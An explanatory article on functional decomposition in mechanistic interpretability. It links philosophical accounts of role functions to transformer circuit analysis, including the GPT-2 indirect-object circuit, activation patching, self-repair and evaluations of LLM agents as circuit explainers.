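# Functional decomposition of learned model components: explaining a part by its role and by the smaller parts that realise it

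## What does it mean to explain a part of a network by its role?

Functional decomposition explains how a system can do something by dividing that ability into simpler ones, assigning these to parts, and showing how the arrangement of the parts combines them into the original ability. Physiologists explain the circulation of the blood this way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside trained neural networks, have adopted this method. They pick out a piece of a network, say what it does for the whole, and then look for the smaller pieces that make it do that.

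A *component* is any piece of a trained network that a researcher chooses to explain, such as a neuron, an attention head, a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, or a piece of a weight matrix. Its *role* is what it does that helps explain an ability of the larger system containing it. Its *realising parts* are the smaller parts whose organised activity lets it play that role. Researchers have to discover both the role and the realising parts because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, people specify how such a network learns but not what it learns.

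### What a transformer consists of

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. It first replaces each token it receives with a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one.

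For what happens after that, most researchers use a picture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each position in the text has a running vector, and every layer of the network adds something to it. This running sum is the *residual stream*. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

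$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big)$$

where $h_0$ holds the starting vectors, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add, $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is what its neurons add, and $h'_k$ is the stream between those two steps. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them adds its negative. A researcher can therefore split the final state of the stream into separate contributions, one for each component, and ask what each of them put there.

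An *attention head* moves information from one position to another. At each position it computes a vector called a query, which it compares with a vector called a key at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of a query and a key measures how well they match, and a normalising step turns the matches into attention weights that sum to one. The weights determine how much the head takes of a third vector, the value, from each position. An output matrix converts what the head takes into the form that it adds to the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that this computation has two separable parts. The query and key matrices determine where the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what the head passes on. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together.

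The other kind of block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. Each of its *neurons* computes a weighted sum of the entries in the stream, passes the result through a nonlinear function (in the simplest version, negative results become zero), and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the function's output, to the stream. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

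All these matrices consist of *weights*, numbers that stay the same whatever text the model is processing. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes from a particular text, including the stream, the queries and keys, and the outputs of neurons. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, without anyone assigning a particular job to a particular head. The weights start at random values. The network then predicts the next token in a large amount of text, and the training procedure calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats this many times.

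### A definition of function

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that a part's function helps explain what the system containing it can do. The heart's pumping, for example, explains circulation. In the 1950s and 1960s, Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel had taken "the function of the heart is to pump blood" to explain why vertebrates have hearts. Cummins objected that artificial pumps can also keep blood flowing in a living body, so from the fact of circulation one can infer only that something is circulating the blood. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly distinguishes asking how something came about from asking how it works. An attention head's role bears on how the model works, while the course of training bears on how the head came about.

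The definition has five variables. With plain letters in place of the Greek ones, it runs as follows:

*X has the function of doing F in system S, relative to an account A of S's ability to do G, if and only if X can do F in S, and A correctly explains how S can do G partly by pointing to X's ability to do F.*

The account A must show how the parts are organised, in enough detail to draw a flow chart. Cummins gives an assembly line as a clear example. The line can make the product because each worker can complete one task and the tasks follow a certain order. A worker's function on the line is the ability of his that this explanation mentions.

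The definition can be applied to a network that continues the text "a b c a b" with "c", where the letters stand for arbitrary tokens. Such a model has detected a repetition. *What Survives the Reset* (2026), a study of the circuits behind this ability, describes how two heads in different layers produce it. The earlier head, a *previous-token head*, attends at every position to the position just before and adds the identity of the token there to the stream. The stream at "c" then carries both the token's own identity and the information "b came before". The later head is an *induction head*. At the final "b", its query matches the key at the position that carries "b came before", so it attends to "c" and copies "c" to the output, whatever the tokens mean.

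| | The heart | The previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| X, the part | the heart | an attention head in an earlier layer |
| S, the system | the circulatory system | the language model |
| F, what the part does | pumps blood | adds to each position the identity of the token before it |
| G, the ability explained | delivering oxygen and calories to the tissues | continuing a sequence that occurred earlier in the text |
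| A, the account | heart, arteries, kidneys and valves, connected in a certain way | the two-step account, in which an induction head uses what the previous-token head added |

The row for A is easy to skip, but a role claim can fail there even when everything above it is true. Researchers usually recognise a previous-token head by a score, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines as the head's average attention from each token to the one before. *What Survives the Reset* applies the label when such a score exceeds 0.5. The score measures only where the head attends, so a head could pass without adding the token's identity to the stream in any usable form. A head could also do F perfectly and still have no function in continuing repetitions, if the model continued them by some other route. Elhage and colleagues found early evidence for A itself. In small attention-only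 models, they found induction heads only where there were at least two layers, as one would expect if an induction head depends on something an earlier head has added.

F needs the same care. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that an experiment can show that a component matters to a behaviour without showing what the component does. They want researchers to state the operation they propose and derive predictions from it. "Head 5 is important for repetition" doesn't say what the head does, so it gives us nothing to enter in the F column.

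### Describing the same head alone, in its system, and from the inside

Cummins never quite settled whether a function is the activity a part performs or the place of that activity in the larger system. Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, noticed this ambiguity and argued that a complete account must describe both, as well as what goes on inside the part.

An *isolated* description covers what an item does on its own, such as the heart contracting. A *contextual* description covers what the item contributes to a larger system, so it must refer to things outside the item. "Expels blood" involves blood, "circulates blood" also involves vessels connected in the right way, and "delivers oxygen" also involves oxygen for the blood to carry. A *constitutive* description explains how the item's own parts produce its activity, such as how the contractions of heart muscle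 make the heart contract. A person can have any of these descriptions without the others; many people know that spark plugs make sparks but not what the sparks are for.

The isolated description of the previous-token head is that it attends one position back and adds a transformed copy of what it finds there. The contextual description is that it supplies the mark "b came before", which a later induction head needs to find the right place to copy from. The constitutive description concerns the weights. *What Survives the Reset* observes that the attention pattern has to depend on position alone, and that the head can achieve this by attending to a constant direction in the residual stream. The value and output matrices then have to carry the token's identity across.

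Craver's slogan for combining the descriptions is "Up for roles, down for mechanisms." Functional decomposition of a component joins the contextual description to the constitutive one. The isolated description connects them because it names the activity that the larger system uses and the smaller parts must produce. But the contextual and constitutive descriptions may not cover the same activity. Suppose a researcher finds the query and key weights that make the head attend one position back. This explains the attention pattern, but not yet how the head can serve an induction head. For that, the output matrix must also place the token's identity along directions that the later head's key matrix responds to.

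In a transformer, one can check part of this connection by multiplying weight matrices, a shortcut physiologists don't have for the heart and kidneys. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, so the earlier head's output weights times the later head's key weights give a single matrix that captures how strongly the later head responds directly to the earlier head's output. Elhage and colleagues call such products "virtual weights". If the product were close to zero for the directions that carry token identity, the previous-token head would pass almost nothing directly to that induction head, however high the previous-token head's score.

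Craver also explained what "organised" means, which the flow-chart image had left vague. He contrasts the circulatory system with a glass of gin. The volume of the gin is the sum of the volumes of its portions, and stirring doesn't change it. A heart and a kidney, however, cannot swap places. To fill a role, a part has to be in the right place, interact with the right neighbours and act at the right time. Order matters in a transformer too. Although the residual stream is a sum, what each layer adds to it depends on what it already contains. A previous-token head in a later layer than the induction head could not supply it with anything, at least within a single forward pass.

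Philosophers tend to start with an ability, and interpretability researchers with the network. On Cummins's view, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, the explainer analyses an ability into simpler abilities and then shows which physical structure has them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a cycle in which researchers divide the network into components, form hypotheses about their roles, test these, and revise the division. Either order can work, but starting from the network risks producing pieces that do not correspond to any role. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports that the pieces suggested by the architecture, such as neurons, parameters and attention heads, often do not correspond cleanly to roles.

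### A role and what fills it

"Pump" names a role that both a heart and a machine of plastic and metal can fill. Philosophers call this *multiple realisation*. Structures that differ in make-up can play the same role because the role fixes what a part must do but not how it does it. Electronics depends on this idea, since each symbol in a schematic diagram, as Cummins remarks, stands for any physical object with a certain capacity.

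Different networks can also fill the same role in different ways. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small, gives pseudocode in which the model adds a position vector to each token's vector at the start. Some other models, including the Pythia family, rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so a previous-token head in a Pythia model has to produce the same attention pattern by different arithmetic. Hu and colleagues also cite findings that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant through training and across model sizes while the components that carry it out change.

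A claim about a part's role can be true of two models even when a claim about the smaller parts that realise that role is true of only one. But knowing the role reveals little about what realises it. Someone who knows that a model continues repetitions, and even that some head in it marks each token with its predecessor, still has to look at the weights to learn how. Similarly, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* points out that a whole model's success at producing the right outputs does not show how it produces them.

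Cummins argues that a part can have a function even if the system does not need it. Removing waste from the blood, for example, is a function of the left kidney, although the right one could normally do this alone. By the same reasoning, a head can have a role even if the model does just as well without it because another head can do the same job.

Whether something counts as a role or as what fills it depends on the level being considered, where a *level* is a position in an ordering of parts and wholes. The previous-token head fills a role in the model's ability to continue repetitions. At the level below, the head's attention pattern is itself an ability to be explained, and the head's weight matrices fill the roles. Craver quotes the philosopher William Lycan on this point and concludes that contextual, isolated and constitutive descriptions are perspectives on one activity, rather than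 a way of dividing the world into functions and structures.

### Several roles for one head

The definition makes every function relative to an ability G, so changing G can change the function. The heart is a pump relative to circulation, but a maker of noises relative to a doctor's ability to hear whether it is beating regularly. If an assembly line makes several products, a worker's skill may be his function in making one of them and irrelevant to another.

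Some critics find this definition too broad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the example of a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. Under the definition the dirt has a function, which seems odd. Cummins replies that the more trivial the analysis is, the less point there is in talking about functions. Others, such as Millikan in *Biofunctions* (2002), distinguish functions in Cummins's sense from "proper functions", which they tie to a history of selection. The broad definition does little harm when the aim is to understand a network, provided that anyone who assigns a role also says which ability it helps to explain.

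Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, a previous-token head, shows why. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* traced the circuit behind this ability, which includes previous-token heads. At the position after the first "John", such a head adds the mark "John came before". At the second "John", induction heads use this mark, which helps the model register which name has occurred twice and favour the other. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested a variant of the sentence in which the other name also occurs twice, and found that head 4.11 behaved almost identically there whether it ran in the whole model or in the circuit alone. Taken alone, the head does the same thing here as in "a b c a b", but its contribution is different because the ability is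 different.

Other heads can help with one task and hurt with another while making the same contribution to the output. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models prompts with four labelled examples of a hidden rule and asked for the label of a fifth item. Among the heads sensitive to the examples, one group, which Wang calls writers, pushed towards the correct label, and another, which Wang calls cancellers, pushed away from it. Silencing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and task, in one case from 54.6% to 61.4%. But one group that counted as cancellers on a rule task supported the correct answer on an antonym task, and suppressed it again on prompts about countries and their capitals. Wang therefore defines both groups relative to a given model, task and measure of the output.

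A canceller has no role on the rule task if G is answering correctly, because no correct account of that success would appeal to it. But we may also want to explain why the model answers as it does, including its mistakes, and the canceller belongs in that account. Craver allows for this when he notes that heart disease has mechanisms too. A part that seems to hinder a narrow G can also help with a broader one. Wang points to earlier work on heads that suppress tokens which other parts of the network predict too strongly. Such a head can look harmful on a single task, but over ordinary text it improves the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often it is right.

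In those cases one could still hope for a fixed description of what each head does alone. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, give reason to doubt that this will always be available. Their prompts stated the same links among three points, A, B and C, but the instruction asked either whether a path led from A through B to C or whether a direct link joined A to C. In the smallest of five models, a fixed nudge to one head moved a particular later head more than twice as far under the direct-link instruction as under the path instruction. In two larger models, the researchers kept the written instruction the same and edited an early internal state so that the model checked a different fact. The same heads then responded to different facts. Here F changes along with G. Knowing the network's task state cut the error in predicting a later head's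 response by 53.6% in Gemma-2-9B but by only 5.0% in Qwen3-14B, compared with a prediction that averaged over both states.

The previous-token head is unusual in having such a clear role. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by the kind of operation it served, excluding attention to a few uninformative tokens. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. *Causal Head Gating* (2025), which scored heads by whether they helped, hindered or made no difference to a task, suggests that heads may lack roles independent of context and may take part in overlapping circuits, where each head's function depends on the others. The definition allows such a head to have several functions, each with its own F, G and A. A phrase such as "the function of head 4.11"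 is then incomplete until someone names the ability.

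## How do researchers find out what a component does?

Experiments on a network seldom show a component's role directly. Hu and colleagues distinguish four claims that researchers tend to conflate: that information is *present* in a component's activity, that the network *uses* that information, that the component is *causally relevant* to a behaviour (changing the component changes the behaviour), and that it has a particular *causal role* (the operation it performs). A network may not use information that is present, and researchers may know that a component affects a behaviour without knowing what operation it performs. Observing a component's activity can support only the weakest claim, that information is present, so researchers have to intervene on the network to support the others.

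*Interpretability in the Wild* is the classic attempt to identify the causal roles of components. Its researchers studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They measured success by the *logit difference*, which here is the logit (the model's score for a possible next token) for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time. The researchers then looked for the *circuit*, the subset of components and connections that produces this behaviour. They identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted them into seven classes named by role.

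### What activates a component

The easiest evidence to collect is when a component is active or, for an attention head, where it attends. In GPT-2 small, three late heads attended from the end of the sentence to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. These attention weights alone don't establish that the heads choose the answer.

In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review why researchers came to distrust conclusions drawn from attention patterns. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could lead to the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing the most-attended tokens from the calculation often had little effect on a model's answer.

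Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property from a component's activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present. Hu and colleagues cite language models that encode grammatical properties their task does not require. They also cite a parallel in human vision, where activity across much of the visual system reveals an object's category, but only some of those areas predict how people categorise it.

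*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer whose activity predicts whether a chatbot will refuse a request. That layer may play no part in the refusal, because an earlier layer might represent something else that affects both the later layer and the refusal.

### What a component adds to the output

The logits are close to a linear function of the residual stream's final state, so a researcher can calculate a head's direct effect on the logit for "Mary" by taking the dot product of the head's output with the vector the model uses to score that name. For the three late heads, attention to a name and output in the direction of that name had a correlation above 0.81.

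This suggested that the heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers took the state of the stream at a name and multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, as if the head had attended only to that name. They checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. For all three heads it was there more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three *Name Mover Heads*. Two other heads lowered the logit of the name they attended to, so the researchers called those *Negative Name Mover Heads*.

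We now have evidence from more than one sentence about what the heads do. But the method works only for components that affect the output directly. A head in an early layer could mark "John" as a repeated name without directly changing the logit of either name, and the answer could still depend on it.

### Removing a component

*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution, or replacing it with a neutral value, to see what changes. The main difficulty is deciding which values count as neutral.

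*Zero ablation* sets the component's output to zero. This can do more damage than intended, because later components may rely on its average output as a constant. *Mean ablation* substitutes the average output over a set of reference inputs. It removes only what varies across that set, so the choice of inputs matters. The indirect-object researchers averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". If they had used normal task sentences, the average would have retained the information that a name occurs twice, because one does in every such sentence. *Resample ablation* copies in the component's output from one other input, which at least guarantees that the component could have produced it.

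If ablating a head changes the answer, the head is causally relevant, at least under the replacement used for its output, but this does not establish its role. Hu and colleagues compare this with experiments on zebra finches. When researchers suddenly silence a particular region of the bird's brain, its singing suffers at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing disrupts downstream regions, so the immediate effect does not isolate what the silenced region does.

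### Copying activity from one run to another

Ablating a component disturbs everything it represents. *Activation patching* is more selective, because it copies a component's activity from one run of the network into another run on a slightly different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The network has to represent that the prompt is in English, that it states a fact, and which landmark it is about. Copying activity from a run on "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so any effect must come from components that process the difference between the two landmarks.

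Suppose a researcher wants to know what one head in the middle of GPT-2 small contributes to choosing "Mary". (The numbers here are invented.) On the clean prompt, our usual sentence, the logit difference is 3. The corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John", and the same measure gives −1. The researcher now runs the corrupted prompt but overwrites the head's output with its output from the clean run, and the score rises to 2. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, uses the standard formula for the share of the gap that a patch restores:

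$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}=\frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)}=0.75$$

The patch restores 75% of the gap, so the head's output must carry something about which name was repeated. At least two kinds of information would fit this result. The output might carry the name itself, so that later heads avoid "John", or the position where the repeated name first appeared, so that later heads avoid the second name in the sentence. In the clean prompt the second name is "John", so both hypotheses predict the same 75%. Repeating the experiment on a thousand sentences of the same form would not distinguish them.

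A third prompt, "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", separates them. The repeated name is still "John", but it now comes first. The researcher copies the head's output from this prompt into the corrupted run, where the first name is "Mary".

| Where the head's output comes from | If it carries the name | If it carries the position |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John … John gave" | avoid "John"; score rises to 2 | avoid the second name, "John"; score rises to 2 |
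| "John and Mary … John gave" | avoid "John"; score rises to 2 | avoid the first name, "Mary"; score stays at −1 |

*Interpretability in the Wild* reports a real experiment of this kind on four heads in GPT-2 small. Reversing the position signal in their joint output took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the name signal took it only to 1.77. So the heads carry both signals, and position matters more. The results roughly fit the formula

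$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,N$$

where $P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. $N$ works the same way for the name, with 0 for an unrelated name. The average error was 7% of the original score.

The 75% in the example also doesn't measure the head's share of the work, because the result of patching depends on which way the activity is copied. Copying clean activity into a corrupted run, or *denoising*, tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activity into a clean run, or *noising*, tests whether the behaviour needs the component. The two tests can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words. Noising the head breaks the completion, so the head is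 necessary. Denoising the head alone restores nothing, because the word "Peace" is still missing. If two heads can each do the whole job, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising either one has no effect because the other is still intact.

The disagreement can be large in practice. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured how much Name Mover Head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9) affects the logit difference, and got 2.58 by denoising and 0.29 by noising. They show that the gap is an interaction, the amount by which the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. In our invented example, denoising the head raised the score by 3. If noising it lowered the clean score from 3 to 2.5, the noising effect would be 0.5 and the interaction would be 0.5 − 3 = −2.5.

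Zhang and Nanda found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that the choice of measure also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference to probability. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can also mislead, because the corrupted model is often confident in the wrong answer. A patch that merely damages the network can weaken that answer and look like a partial success.

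### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Ordinary patching lets a change spread through all later layers, so it does not show which route mattered. Researchers studying indirect-object identification therefore developed *path patching*, which changes only what one head sends to a chosen receiver. They ran the model on the sentence with that head altered and every other head held at its original output, and recorded what the receiver computed. They then ran the model on the sentence again, changing only the receiver to its recorded value.

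The researchers started at the output. They identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as the Name Movers because altering what these heads sent directly to the logits lowered the logit difference. Next they asked why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", and found four heads that affect the Name Movers' queries. When they altered those four heads, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John". They called the four *S-Inhibition Heads*, where S stands for the subject of the sentence. These heads attend to the second "John", so the researchers looked for heads that write information at that position, and then for the heads that those depend on.

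| Class | Heads | Proposed role in choosing "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | mark the token after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | signal the same repetition, using the Previous Token Heads' marks |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | carry this information to the end, steering attention away from "John" |
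| Name Mover | 3 | attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | take over the copying if the Name Movers are missing |

The evidence for these roles is uneven. The researchers tested the Name Movers' attention, copying and direct effect on the output. They studied the Duplicate Token Heads through path patching and attention patterns, but did not examine the weights to confirm that these heads detect repetition. The Induction Heads seem to supply a position here instead of copying a token, and the researchers did not work out how. They also left out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of these together left the model unable to do the task.

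To check the whole account, the researchers ran the circuit with all other heads ablated, and it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. They call this measure faithfulness. In a stricter sense, an explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the network computes, which similar answers do not guarantee. A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compares their logit differences. The two stayed close when the researchers removed randomly chosen sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for sets that would make the two differ, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's original logit difference.

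An explanation is more persuasive if it correctly predicts how the model handles new sentences. The circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, so repeating both names should cause more errors. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. This supports the claim that the model uses repetition, but leaves open whether these seven classes are the best way to divide up the circuit.

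### When other heads make up for a missing one

The researchers found the last class in the table, the backups, when they removed all three Name Movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to copy the name. Researchers call this *self-repair*, and it can make both kinds of head look unimportant in ablation results. Other heads make up for the loss of the Name Movers, and the backups do little until the Name Movers are gone.

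In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this on their own set of sentences. Removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also froze the backups at their original outputs, so that they could not respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

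They also prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head if researchers measure heads only in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already removed, and measure how much its effect grows. This method ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure dropped to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so these backups respond to the loss of the Name Movers in particular. However, the method requires researchers to know the main heads already, and its results elsewhere were weaker. Across twelve tests on four kinds of head, growth in effect agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

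Some of the repair comes from the Negative Name Movers rather than from spare heads. These two heads lower the logit of a name that earlier heads are already promoting. Without the Name Movers, they attend to that name less and so suppress it less. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to them. An engineer who saw only the final score might infer that the network contains a replacement part, when much of the recovery comes from weaker suppression.

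The label "backup" can be misleading. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight backup heads had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were present, which suggests that they help all the time. Another backup head, 11.2, hurt performance in the intact model but helped once the Name Movers were removed.

Self-repair also occurs on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found it across model sizes and families, especially for heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablation still tends to reveal that a head is important but understates how much it contributes. Ablation alone measures how the network performs after it has adjusted to the head's removal. To learn what the head contributes in the intact network, researchers can hold the later heads fixed while they change it.

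### Testing a stated algorithm

In the most demanding experiments, researchers write down an algorithm and check whether the network behaves like it when they change an intermediate step. A simple algorithm for the indirect-object task might read the three names, set a variable $P$ to the place where the repeated name first occurred, and output the name in the other place. The researchers then propose that some part of the network, such as the joint output of the S-Inhibition Heads, carries $P$.

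In our usual sentence, "John" comes second, so $P$ is 2. In "When Tom and Anna went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", $P$ is 1. If we replace the first sentence's $P$ with the second's, the algorithm outputs "John". So if the proposal is right, copying the S-Inhibition Heads' output from the second sentence to the first should make the network output "John" too. If the second sentence repeats "Anna" instead, $P$ is 2 in both, and copying should change nothing. Researchers call each swap an *interchange intervention*. If the network and the algorithm give the same outputs across all the swaps, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, which means it correctly describes the network's causal structure at a coarser level.

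The patching results from *Interpretability in the Wild* can test this algorithm. With the position reversed and unrelated names, the logit difference fell to −1.96, so the model favoured "John", as the algorithm predicts. With the same position and unrelated names, the algorithm predicts that the difference should stay at 3.55, but it fell to 2.45. An algorithm with only $P$ is therefore incomplete, because the heads also carry the name. Ablation could not have revealed this, since removing the heads would hurt the model's performance whichever signal they carried.

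An interchange intervention is also basically activation patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. It is a stronger test because the proposed algorithm predicts a particular answer for every swap, including swaps that should change nothing. *Causal scrubbing* takes this further by replacing activity throughout the network wherever the hypothesis implies that doing so should make no difference. Joshi and colleagues stress that interventions support claims only about the changes and prompts that researchers tested. Even if an algorithm scores perfectly, a different one might make the same predictions for all of those.

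### Why one experiment fits several roles

Neuroscientists have faced this problem for longer. *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025) discusses experiments on the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Researchers in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory tagged cells there that were active while mice explored a new place. They later reactivated those cells while shocking the mice somewhere else. When the mice were back in the original place, where they had never been shocked, they froze in fear. The researchers concluded that the cells stored a memory of the place.

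Mace counts at least six functions that would fit these results. The cells might store the whole memory or part of it, or hold an index to a memory stored in the cortex. They might help keep similar memories apart, complete a memory from a fragment, or adjust the activity of another region that does one of these things. The researchers settled on storage largely because earlier work had led them to look for stored memories there.

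Mace recommends *subtractive analysis*, in which researchers choose a few candidate functions and vary the experiment so that each would produce a different result. Bernier and colleagues, for example, inhibited the dentate gyrus when mice returned to the place where they had received shocks. The mice still froze, so the region seemed to have no part in retrieving memories. But mice that had previously visited a similar, harmless place froze less under the same treatment. The researchers inferred that the region helps mice tell similar places apart. The prompt that separated the name from the position likewise distinguished between candidate functions of the S-Inhibition Heads.

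Interpretability researchers can routinely alter one part of a neural network while holding the rest fixed. This is a large advantage over neuroscientists, who, Mace notes, cannot do the same in a brain circuit. But another difficulty she raises applies to both fields. Researchers can only use an experiment to choose among functions that someone has already thought of, and these usually come from earlier research. For example, the indirect-object researchers tested for name and position because they had thought of both.

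### Can language models do the work?

Proposing and testing candidate roles is slow, so researchers have begun to use AI agents to do it. Published circuits are a poor test of these agents' ability because the agents may already know them from training. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues show that GPT-5 could describe the indirect-object circuit from memory, including its Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads, although it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

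*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using 84 small transformers with known circuits, containing 163 components in all. To give every component a known role, the makers of these networks started from short programs, such as one that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". They then trained each network with interchange interventions, so that swapping a component's activity had the same effect as swapping the matching variable in the program.

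The agent received the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it recorded observations, proposed a role, and wrote and ran code to test it, with up to three attempts. It then chose one of five labels, such as "indicator" for a component that detects a property or "aggregator" for one that combines information across positions. It also described the component's role and the task in words. Two language models graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted.

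| Model running the agent | Correct role labels | Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The label scores overstate the agents' ability, because 72 of the 163 components were "mappers" and an agent that always gave that answer would score 44%. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best agents received less than 60% of the available credit for them.

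The agents were better at proposing roles than at testing them. In a sample of 17 components, almost all the hypotheses from the three stronger models followed from what the agent had observed. But in one case, an agent proposed that an MLP detected spam by combining features from earlier tokens, then planned an experiment that did not test whether the MLP combined them. Without the testing stage, Claude's label accuracy fell only from 79% to 73%, so most of its correct labels did not depend on the experiments. When the researchers gave Claude Code the same materials without the prescribed steps, it intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 tasks.

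Khan and colleagues also tried the agents on an ordinary trained model, Llama-3-8B, using a circuit of ten components that adds three numbers. Human graders judged eight of Claude's role descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct and three partly correct, and Gemini had one correct and two partly correct. Gemini often went wrong by treating a component whose output pointed towards the correct answer as a cause of that answer, even where interventions showed that the component made little difference.

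## How is a component broken into the parts that realise its role?

After identifying what a component does, researchers still have to explain how it does it. For attention heads, they look for the explanation in the weights. Some of their most complete explanations are for two kinds of head, one that copies earlier words and one that suppresses them. One complication is that different small networks trained to do arithmetic may fill the same role in different ways.

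### The two halves of an attention head

Elhage and colleagues write the two separable parts of an attention head as products of its weight matrices. One product combines the query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and the other combines the value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, the head's match score between that position and an earlier position $j$ is, leaving out a constant scaling,

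$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

The normalising step, called softmax, turns the scores into attention weights, and the head then adds a weighted sum to the stream at position $i$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

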